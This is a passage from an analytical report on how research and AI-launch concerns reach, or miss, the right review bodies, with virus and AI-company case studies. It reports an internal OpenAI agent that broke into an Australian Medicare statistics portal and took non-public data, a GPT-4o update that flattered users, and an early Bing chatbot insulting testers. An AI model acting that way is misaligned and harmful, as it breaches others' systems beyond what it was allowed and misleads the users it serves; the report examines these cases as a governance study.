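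The reviewers also considered eight ways to manage the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. On average, two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of these measures, close to the 58% expected by chance. Experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%, and two people who endorsed measures at random at that rate would both say yes 9% of the time and both say no 49% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project, largely because few experts wanted to do either.

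Two of the eight experts who answered for the insect project would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts hold that view, the chance that a randomly chosen IRE of five includes none of them is 0.75^5, or about 24%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51%. Two similar universities could therefore reach different decisions because of who happened to be on the committee. But these percentages are based on very few people. If only 10% of all experts would stop the insect project, the chance of a committee without a dissenter would be 59%, and if 40% would, it would be 8%.

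The experts disagreed just as much about the whole field. Greene and colleagues asked them what percentage of current synthetic biology research had the potential to be DURC, and the answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. Greene and colleagues themselves believe that the large majority of projects have little or no such potential. Screeners who disagree this widely will send different projects to an IRE.

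Real committees probably agree more than these reviewers did. Members of an IRE discuss a project and can ask the researcher for more information, while the experts in the study worked alone from a short packet. Greene and colleagues also chose projects that had already raised some concern, from a competition that bans the most dangerous pathogens, so there were no obviously safe or dangerous cases to agree on. The result is best read as measuring disagreement about borderline projects.

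Borderline projects are the hardest to route, however, and the July 2026 policy may have created more of them. None of the four projects would have required formal DURC review under the US rules in force at the time, because they did not involve the listed agents or effects. With the list of agents gone, researchers have to make more of these judgments themselves, usually alone.

### A questionnaire that nobody has tested for accuracy

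A standard set of questions can help researchers with the first decision. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free online questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. Its 15 questions cover the organism, the knowledge the research would produce, and the possible consequences of misuse. One asks whether the research may make the agent more virulent, and another whether it could affect how doctors diagnose the disease. Researchers can answer yes, no or unknown.

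A single "yes" or "unknown" means the researcher should talk to a biorisk adviser, and the more "yes" answers there are, the more likely the project has dual-use potential. Fifteen "no" answers mean dual-use potential is unlikely, though the tool's designers warn that nobody can rule it out. The designers recommend repeating the questionnaire during the project and before publication, because the answers may change as results come in.

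That is a low threshold for a conversation. If a harmless project had a 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each of the 15 questions, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster in the same projects, which would lower the figure. A conversation with an adviser takes far less work than a full review, so many false alarms may be acceptable.

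Vennis and colleagues had a committee of researchers, safety officers and other experts check whether the questions were relevant, complete and easy to understand. They do not report a test of whether the answers were right. Such a test would need a set of projects with known classifications, which researchers would run through the questionnaire without seeing the correct answers. The Biosecurity Office can't reconstruct this test from past use, because the tool doesn't send it any answers, for security reasons. A more basic problem is that someone has to supply the known classifications, and Greene and colleagues' experts could not agree on them.

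Their study includes a rough test of whether a questionnaire changes anyone's mind. Students rated each project twice, once after reading about it and again after working through the questions from the government's guide. On average, their ratings did not change, so a completed questionnaire is weak evidence that someone has reconsidered the risk. The Quickscan might change more minds, because it uses different questions and gives an example from the literature for each. It could also prompt a useful conversation without changing the researcher's own opinion.

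### Errors in deciding whether a study needs an IRB

The evidence on IRBs is better because the categories are more precise. The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research, including many surveys and interviews, from ordinary IRB review, but someone still has to decide that a study qualifies. The regulations allow researchers to have the authority to exempt their own work, but the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) has long recommended against this because of the potential conflict of interest.

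Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, compared the level of review that 313 approved protocols had received with the level indicated by OHRP's decision charts. Of 60 protocols that institutions had treated as exempt, 10 should have had IRB review, including 4 that needed review by the full board. That is an error rate of 17%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%.

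Few mistakes went in the other direction. The charts matched 97.8% of the 140 decisions to use the full board. The full board is the highest level of review, so the other three or so protocols presumably received more review than they needed. The charts matched 93.8% of the 113 decisions to use expedited review, which is faster.

The 17% is the share of exempted studies that needed review. The 10 wrongly exempted studies were only about 4% of all those in the sample that needed review, because the sample also contained roughly 250 protocols that did go to a board, most of which belonged there. The 4% depends on the mix of protocols in the audit, and neither figure includes studies that researchers never submitted to anyone.

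In a larger project, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions, built an online tool that uses researchers' answers about a study to determine whether it is exempt. From 2014 to 2017, ten universities tried it on 542 cases while their IRBs judged the same studies independently. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, researchers needed less than 15 minutes on average, and the tool's decisions matched the IRB's in 81% of the 264 cases that it fully processed.

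The summary suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94%. That figure excludes at least 10 disagreements in which the university had stricter rules than the government, and up to 23 in which researchers had misunderstood the exempt categories. Leaving out the 10 is fair, but the 23 should count, because the risk of letting researchers decide is that they will misunderstand the categories. With the 23 included, agreement is about 85% (224 of 264).

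Even that figure covers only the easier half of the cases. The tool set aside about 30% of the 542 because they involved children, prisoners, a teacher's own students or similar complications. It set aside another 120, more than a fifth of the total, because the answers suggested that researchers had trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". Those terms are much more familiar than "significant negative societal consequences". The tool was also poor at spotting studies that collected both sensitive information, such as reports of crimes or drug use, and details that could identify the participants. Its designers later added questions to send those studies to the IRB.

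The 81% doesn't show which error was more common, since the summary does not separate studies that the tool wrongly exempted from those it wrongly sent for review. Other evidence suggests that institutions often review too much. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined the policies of the 50 leading US research institutions and found "over-compliance", in which exempt studies frequently go through the same process as research that is not exempt. They studied written policies, and staff may handle some cases more quickly than the rules suggest. The finding is compatible with Hall and colleagues' audit, because an institution can review many harmless surveys unnecessarily and still wrongly exempt other studies.

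Boards also sometimes classify the same study differently. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one study through approval at 14 hospitals. In the study, nurses recorded everyday problems on their wards. One hospital accepted the coordinating university's approval. Of the 13 that did their own review, 11 used the expedited process and 2 sent the study to the full board. The boards agreed fairly well, but the organizers had given every hospital the same template application, already approved by one board, and helped staff answer questions. Researchers who write their own applications would probably get more varied results.

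### Why nobody knows the rate of under-referral

There is little reason to expect the 17% figure from the IRB audit to hold for catastrophic risk review. Mistakes on borderline projects are probably more common in catastrophic risk review, because judging whether a project could lead to a pandemic depends on a prediction, while the IRB exemption categories come with decision charts. But most life science projects are far from borderline, which should make mistakes rarer overall.

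The audit's method would also be hard to copy. Hall and colleagues could find errors in a sample of 60 because errors were common. In the example with 10,000 projects, only about one in 9,500 of the cleared projects needed catastrophic risk review. An auditor who checked 60 or even 600 of them would almost certainly find no errors. As a rule of thumb, an error-free sample of n projects shows only that the error rate is probably below 3/n. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, an auditor would need an error-free sample of about 30,000 projects.

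A more practical method is to have two people screen the same projects without seeing each other's answers. Suppose one correctly flags 12 dangerous projects, the other correctly flags 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first screener caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20 dangerous projects. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the screeners' mistakes are independent. If neither has thought of a danger, both will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Someone must also confirm which flagged projects really are dangerous. No published study seems to have tried this with dual-use research, so the rate of under-referral remains unknown.

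No one has measured how often AI companies misclassify launches in either direction. Estimating an error rate would require a record of the launches that staff decided not to send to the catastrophic risk body, and OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to keeping one. A company could still run the two-screener test on its own launches. It could also test a sample of the small updates that staff let through without catastrophic risk review. Testing the updates would reveal models more capable than staff had assumed, but only for capabilities the company already knows how to test.

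## What happened when concerns reached the wrong body?

The rate of under-referral is unknown, but some individual cases are well documented. Of the eight below, three concern virus research and five concern AI companies. In most of them, people still disagree about whether the concern went to the wrong body. The evidence is generally better for the virus cases, because auditors and congressional staff could demand documents. For the AI companies, it comes mostly from journalists, testimony in a lawsuit and the companies' own accounts.

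### EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus grant

In 2014, NIH began funding a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, on how bat coronaviruses might infect people. The awards eventually totaled about $3.7 million. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which made hybrid coronaviruses. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), gives the fullest account of how NIH handled the risk.

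Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that paid for the project, had to classify it. In May 2016, after reading a progress report, they told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the government's funding pause on experiments that could make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to have any potential to cause disease. It also offered to stop work on any hybrid virus that grew much better than expected and to tell NIAID immediately.

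NIAID's internal dual-use group had the grant on the agenda of a weekly meeting in June 2016. In July, NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, and made a version of EcoHealth's safeguard a condition of the grant. It looked at the project again in 2018 and decided that the department's new rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens did not cover it either, and the department-level reviewers never saw the grant.

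The inspector general's auditors did not judge whether NIAID was right, a scientific question beyond their expertise, but they noted that NIAID's procedure told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project to the institute's internal committee. In the spring of 2020, staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pandemic pathogens in a second EcoHealth application. They asked for more information, decided within a week that the work did not qualify, and never sent it to the committee. They again added a condition that EcoHealth stop work and report if it got certain results.

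For the research year that began in June 2018, the first grant required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded that of the natural strain by more than one log (tenfold). The research might then need department-level review. NIAID had in effect replaced a referral before the work with a possible referral during it. That can be reasonable when nobody knows what an experiment will produce, but it depends on someone reporting the result and someone else noticing if the report does not come.

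EcoHealth's report on that year was due at the end of September 2019. NIH staff should have asked about a missing report within 30 days, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone did so until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report on August 3, 2021, more than two years after the research year had ended, and NIH concluded from it that a virus had passed the growth limit.

EcoHealth disputes most of this. It told the auditors that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the report in July 2019. The auditors found a draft from that month but no messages about a technical problem. EcoHealth also maintained that NIH had misread the result, and that the previous year's report, submitted on time, had already described the experiment. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. In November 2021 it asked for the original laboratory notebooks,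 but the Wuhan institute did not respond when EcoHealth passed on the request.

EcoHealth's complaint about the word "immediately" was stronger. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual progress report is not immediate notification, but they found that NIH had never defined how EcoHealth should give notice or how soon. NIH promised to write a definition.

HHS moved to exclude EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. EcoHealth and its president, Peter Daszak, contested the move and in September proposed an agreement instead, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.* (2025). HHS barred both for five years in January 2025, according to the House Oversight Committee Republicans' announcement, *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that the investigating subcommittee had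 received nothing indicating that the grant led to the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either disputed experiment was connected to the pandemic.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

On October 14, 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, on why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild. They had combined omicron's spike, the protein that sticks out from the virus's surface, with the rest of an older strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice it infected, while omicron killed none (Gillum and Vogel, 2022). The older strain killed all the mice it infected, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to probe Boston University's research involving lab-made COVID-19 strain*. Whether the scientists had "enhanced" a virus therefore depended on which parent strain a reviewer compared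 the hybrid with.

The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved the study, but the federal reviewers of enhanced pandemic pathogens did not see it. Six days after the preprint appeared, NIH (2022) wrote to the university about the study because the scientists had listed several NIH grants as funding.

The university replied that the experiments were exempt from the extra federal review because it had paid for them itself. According to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, the university said NIAID's money had helped develop tools and platforms that the scientists used but had not directly funded the research. Gloria Waters (2022), the university's head of research, told NIH that the scientists should not have cited three of the five grants. She thought it right to mention the other two, which had paid for instruments.

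If her account is correct, the federal rules did not cover the study when it began, and the mistake was in the acknowledgements. But the exemption depended on the source of funding, not on danger, and the same experiment would have needed a federal decision if one of the NIH grants had paid the salaries.

Experts disagreed about whether the study should have gone to department-level review. Syra Madad, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that it "certainly looks like it meets the criteria" and called the episode "an epic communication failure". Other scientists told them that reviewers would probably have approved it. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, considered the experiments relatively low-risk because newer variants had already displaced both parent strains. In The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute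 UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022), the university called the first press coverage "false and inaccurate" and maintained that it had met all its regulatory obligations.

This is a plausible case of under-referral that did no harm. The university still faced a federal inquiry, which it might have avoided by consulting NIH before the work started.

### The mpox proposal at NIH

NIH also does research in its own laboratories, where it is funder, employer and reviewer. In 2022, Bernard Moss, a NIAID scientist, told the magazine *Science* about an experiment that would combine a deadlier strain of mpox (formerly monkeypox) with one that spreads more easily. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee estimated that the resulting virus might kill 10% to 15% of the people it infected, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*.

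NIAID's own biosafety committee had approved the proposal in June 2015. No higher body seems to have reviewed it, and the rules then probably did not require it. The funding pause in force covered only flu, MERS and SARS viruses, and mpox was not among the 15 agents in the 2014 policy on dual-use research. The Washington Examiner reports that the work would also have fallen outside the official definition of gain-of-function research, because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. The biosafety committee was arguably the correct body under rules that had a gap.

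Most of the dispute is about the responses to Congress's questions. Committee staff began inquiring in October 2022, and officials and Moss insisted that the experiment was hypothetical and had never taken place. In April 2023, HHS told Republican lawmakers that there had been no formal proposal, according to a correction to STAT's profile of Moss. Axios (2024) reported that HHS eventually admitted the team had received approval.

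In a June 2024 interim report, the Republican staff accused health officials of having "repeatedly obstructed and misled the Committee" over 18 months, as quoted in The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. In July, committee leaders threatened a subpoena if the agencies did not hand over documents by August 8, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents About Risky MPVX Experiment*.

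The report came from one party's staff, and whether anyone did the experiment remains contested. The 2015 approval shows that HHS was wrong to deny that there had been a formal proposal, but it does not show that Moss's denial was false, because a committee can approve an experiment that nobody carries out. The approval was in NIAID's own files, so finding it should not have required a congressional inquiry.

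### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021. In 2023, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. It said they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft apparently tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI had released the model and without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. This account comes from an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes. It isn't publicly known who at Microsoft made the decision, but they may have thought a limited test did not count as a release.

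One tester wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wanted the company to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service worker who answered did not seem to know what the bot was, and asked whether this was a Bing issue. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reported on these posts in February 2023, after people in the United States had begun getting similar replies from the public version.

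An insulting chatbot is an ordinary product problem, and the complaints went to product support. They were also early evidence of how a new and unusually capable model behaved outside the laboratory. A deployment safety board would want that evidence, but nobody seems to have told the support staff that such a board existed.

The test also became part of a dispute inside OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Altman, the chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that one director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one.

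Toner recalled in remarks reported by Fortune (2024) that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern, and that the four who voted to fire him in 2023 had stopped believing what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the process is consistent with the reports, because the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test and before the public launch.

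### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A later disagreement was about whether a model needed to go to the same board. The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, an upgraded version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer during the disagreement, described it under oath in a video deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026.

Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need the board's review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went to the board anyway. AI Directory's account agrees on the main points.

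Murati's account is her sworn memory of a private conversation, so what Altman said and whether he believed it remain contested. By her account, the mistake lasted only until she called the lawyer. The model reached the right body because she doubted what she had heard and was senior enough to send it there herself. An engineer two levels below her might have accepted the claim that the lawyers had cleared it.

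### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model," a classification OpenAI made itself, and would not get its own card.

The classification was defensible. A model can be much better than its predecessor at some tasks without being the company's most capable. According to OpenAI's launch post, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time, but OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, later the same week. The OpenAI system card for o3 and a smaller model reports that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the test results and found both models below the High threshold in every Tracked Category. If o3 was below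 the threshold, GPT-4.1 very probably was too.

It is not publicly known whether the SAG also looked at GPT-4.1. The model may have been reviewed, but without a system card outsiders could not check. Some results appeared about a month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It scored much higher, 0.96, against attempts that people had written. These figures measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

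The main objection is that the rule depends on the word "frontier", which has no fixed meaning, and the company applying it avoids work and publicity by deciding that it does not fit. The answer was probably right in this case, but a spokesperson could have given the same explanation if it had been wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had, and it began to flatter people and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, as OpenAI wrote in its later account of the mistake. But they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name.

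The launch team also had results from automated tests, which generally looked good, and from a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, presumably partly because it flattered them. OpenAI went ahead with the launch. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

Complaints came quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it "fell short" and promised changes to its training and safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was relying on automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. That is easier to see afterwards, because testers of a new model probably often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped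 every launch for that reason would release very little.

Sending the concern to the SAG would not have helped, because flattery was not one of the Tracked Categories. The testers were already talking to the right kind of body, an ordinary launch review. But they had only an impression that conflicted with the numbers, and no test could support it well enough to justify stopping the launch.

### The Medicare breach

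Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It took both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released at a senator's request.

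OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after going back over billions of training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

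| Period in 2026 | Length | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days | OpenAI apparently found the breach only by going back over old runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | No public explanation |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | The email went to a public inbox, and Services Australia checked the flaw before telling other parts of the government |

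The long wait therefore had more than one cause. The first period was a failure of monitoring, because nobody had noticed the incident and so nobody could refer it. The last period was partly a triage failure, to which both sides contributed. OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent to an address meant for outsiders who find bugs, and the agency at first treated the report as a possible bug.

The 29 days in the middle remain unexplained. OpenAI may have spent them checking what the agent had done, taking legal advice or looking for the right person to tell. Or someone may have classified the breach as a routine security finding that could wait, which is the only one of these possibilities that would be a triage failure. The public record doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the SAG heard of the breach during that time. The period was nearly twice the longest reporting deadline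 that California, New York or the EU sets for AI developers, though probably none of those rules required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about a breach that injured nobody.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese also told Altman he was disappointed, and that three other government systems may have been affected.

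Albanese alleged that the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only that it had read aggregate statistics and file names, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). But OpenAI had told Services Australia in a September 10 email, which came out later, that the agent created a small test file on the server. Both sides agreed that there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

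### Comparing the causes

Four causes recur in these cases: the definition was vague or too narrow, whoever did the classifying had a stake in the answer, nobody monitored the trigger, and no review body could or would block the work.

| Case | Poor definition | Interested classifier | Unmonitored trigger | No effective block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoHealth grant | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Boston University | Yes | Yes | No | No |
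| Mpox proposal | Yes, too narrow | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 in India | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unclear | Yes, if Murati is right | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, no test for flattery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medicare breach | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |

Every case in the table had a classifier with a stake in the result, at least to some degree, but this cannot by itself explain why these eight went wrong, because scientists and companies also classify their own work in nearly all the cases that go well. EcoHealth gets a "partly" because NIAID made the formal decision, though EcoHealth designed the safeguard and was responsible for reporting when a virus passed the limit. A classifier's stake probably matters most when the definition is also poor, because a person who wants a certain answer can only get it honestly when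 the rule leaves room. Boston University could argue over what counted as federal funding, and OpenAI could decide what "frontier" meant, without misstating a fact.

The growth limit in the EcoHealth grant is the clearest example of the opposite problem. It was far more exact than "reasonably anticipated", the phrase NIAID staff had to interpret when deciding whether to make a referral. NIH had a number, a reporting requirement and a named official to receive the report. It still learned nothing for almost two years after the report was due, because nobody noticed that it was late. The Medicare breach was similar in that the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs.

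The cases in which nobody blocked the work differ more than the table suggests. The joint board was supposed to review GPT-4 before its release, but Microsoft reportedly went ahead with a test in India without that review. With the flattering GPT-4o update, the people in charge of the launch could have stopped it, but they decided the evidence favored going ahead. Giving reviewers more power might have changed what happened in India, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o unless the reviewers also trusted the testers' impressions.

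GPT-4 Turbo is the only one of the eight cases in which somebody caught the problem before launch. It was caught because a second person checked the claim with its supposed source. One case isn't enough to tell how often such a check would work.

Any list like this is also biased toward referrals that went wrong. These cases became public through an audit, a preprint, a magazine interview, a lawsuit, journalists, angry users and the release of government emails. When a project goes to the right committee, people outside the organization rarely hear about it, whether or not the committee asks for a change.

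A few routing decisions appear in routine documents. In January 2026, an NIH biosafety committee agreed that a proposed experiment with mice raised no dual-use concerns, but still found that it met the criteria for review by the institutional review entity (IRE), according to minutes that NIH (2026) posted. The committee erred on the side of inclusion. Boston University's *May 2025 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a negative decision, stating in a single sentence that a project on dangerous viruses, including a strain of mpox, did not meet the criteria for high-risk review. The sentence doesn't give the committee's reasons, but an outsider can at least question it.

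To find out which of the four causes leads to errors, someone would have to compare the failures with a sample of ordinary decisions of the same kind. The minutes that universities must now post are probably the best place to start. AI companies publish nothing similar about the launches they decide not to refer for review.

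## Which risks fall between the two reviews?

Some risks go unreviewed even when everyone follows the rules. An institutional review board (IRB) looks for harm to the people in a study, and a catastrophic risk body looks for a short list of rare disasters, so neither is clearly responsible for other dangers. Research can harm society without harming its participants. Dangerous work can be exempt because of who funds it or because it is done entirely on a computer. A company can decide that manipulation by AI doesn't meet its definition of a catastrophe. Small harms can add up to a very large one while reviewers consider them one at a time.

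### Effects on society

In its version of the Common Rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (2021) tells IRBs not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as research risks. Its example is a study's effect on public policy.

The main argument for this exclusion is that it protects research whose findings might be unwelcome. Suppose an economist wants to test whether a monthly cash payment makes people work less. Without the exclusion, a board member who supports such payments could vote against the study because politicians might use the results to cut the payments, a reason unrelated to the volunteers' safety. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* cites the exclusion when discussing a similar conflict of interest, in which a state health department reviews a study whose results might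 oblige the department to act. Another argument is that board members have no special ability to predict what governments and companies will do with a finding years later.

But the exclusion applies only to risks, because the same paragraph of the rule lets a board count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favor. A board reviewing a study of face recognition may therefore consider that the results could help police find missing children, but not that a government could use them to track protesters. A catastrophic risk body probably wouldn't see the study, because it involves no pathogen and nobody expects mass deaths.

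Other countries mostly leave their committees more freedom. Mark Rothstein of UC Irvine led a comparison of biomedical research rules in 22 countries. Only the United States prohibited committees from considering a study's wider social or long-term implications. Some countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom, require committees to consider the social implications. These are only written rules, though, and a committee can meet such a requirement with one sentence in its minutes.

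Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email from his colleague Debra Satz about a rejected grant proposal. She had pointed out that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects, not risks to human society. The Stanford CASBS page on the review defines society as ranging from small groups to all of humanity.

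The review began in 2020 with AI projects seeking money from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Applicants write a statement explaining how their project might harm society and how they would reduce that harm. A panel of faculty from different fields reads the statement and, if it has concerns, works with the applicants on a better plan. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. Tying the review to funding gives researchers a reason to take part while they can still change the project.

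*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people the work would affect, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of the researchers, all who answered were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. So few answered that the true share who felt this could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

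These results are encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers were rating a process that controlled their funding, and there was no comparison group of projects that skipped it. Changing a project's design also may not reduce harm. Still, dual use was among the panel's most common concerns, so a review of social effects may also find some projects that belong in catastrophic risk review.

Drawing on five years of running the process, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the National Science Foundation to build similar reflection into its own grants. Their submission, published by Stanford HAI (2024), also describes administrative problems in setting up such a process and how the team dealt with them. The review's main limit is that it covers only participating grant programs, so a Stanford researcher funded elsewhere may never go through it.

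Another option is to give IRBs the job. Chapman and colleagues recommended large changes to the boards so that they could deal with harm to groups. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) shared the concern but disagreed with the solution. Their caution seems justified, because an IRB that already struggles to decide which surveys are exempt would also have to predict the social effects of every study it reviews.

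### Work that the pathogen rules leave out

The July 2026 U.S. policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research depends on federal money and physical organisms, which are only loosely related to danger. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part.

Suppose a team uses an AI model to design a version of a virus that existing antibodies would not recognize. Neither the IRB nor the biosafety committee has anything to review. If the team asks NIH for money to make the virus, the policy applies and someone has to classify the project. But if the team publishes the genetic sequence instead, another laboratory could make the virus with private money, and perhaps nobody would review either step.

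A university with federal funding might still have to review the design work, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But DGOF research must be "with a biological agent", and a sequence on a computer probably isn't one. The design could therefore be dangerous information that the policy counts as a harm to society and still fall outside the definition of DGOF research.

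There are reasonable arguments for leaving this work out. A computer file cannot infect anyone, many designs would fail in the laboratory, and reviewing every bioinformatics project would take up most of a committee's time. But this means review comes only when someone wants to make the organism, and by then the design may be public. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop a project.

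Funding creates a separate gap.

| Type of laboratory work | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded project | A written determination, and local and national review if it is potential DGOF research |
| Privately funded project at an institution with federal life sciences funding | The institution must evaluate the project and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main funding agency once a year |
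| Project at an institution without federal funding | Nothing, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

Boston University said it paid for its hybrid coronavirus research with its own money. If that work counted as potential DGOF research, it would now belong in the middle row, and the university would have to report it, which is an improvement on the old rules. But an annual report could reach the agency after the experiment was over, and the policy only encourages institutions to have plans for stopping such work.

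Institutions without federal funding risk losing eligibility for future grants and contracts if they ignore the advice. That may matter to a biotechnology company that hopes for a defense contract, but hardly to a start-up with wealthy investors and no plans to apply. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research would require a new law, and they leave private research to a working group.

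### Where OpenAI and Google put manipulation

OpenAI removed manipulation from its catastrophic risk rules and later added it to a different set of rules. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the highest threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests.

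In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and did not keep it for further research. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without specifying which ones, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supported a coalition that develops ways to show where digital content came from.

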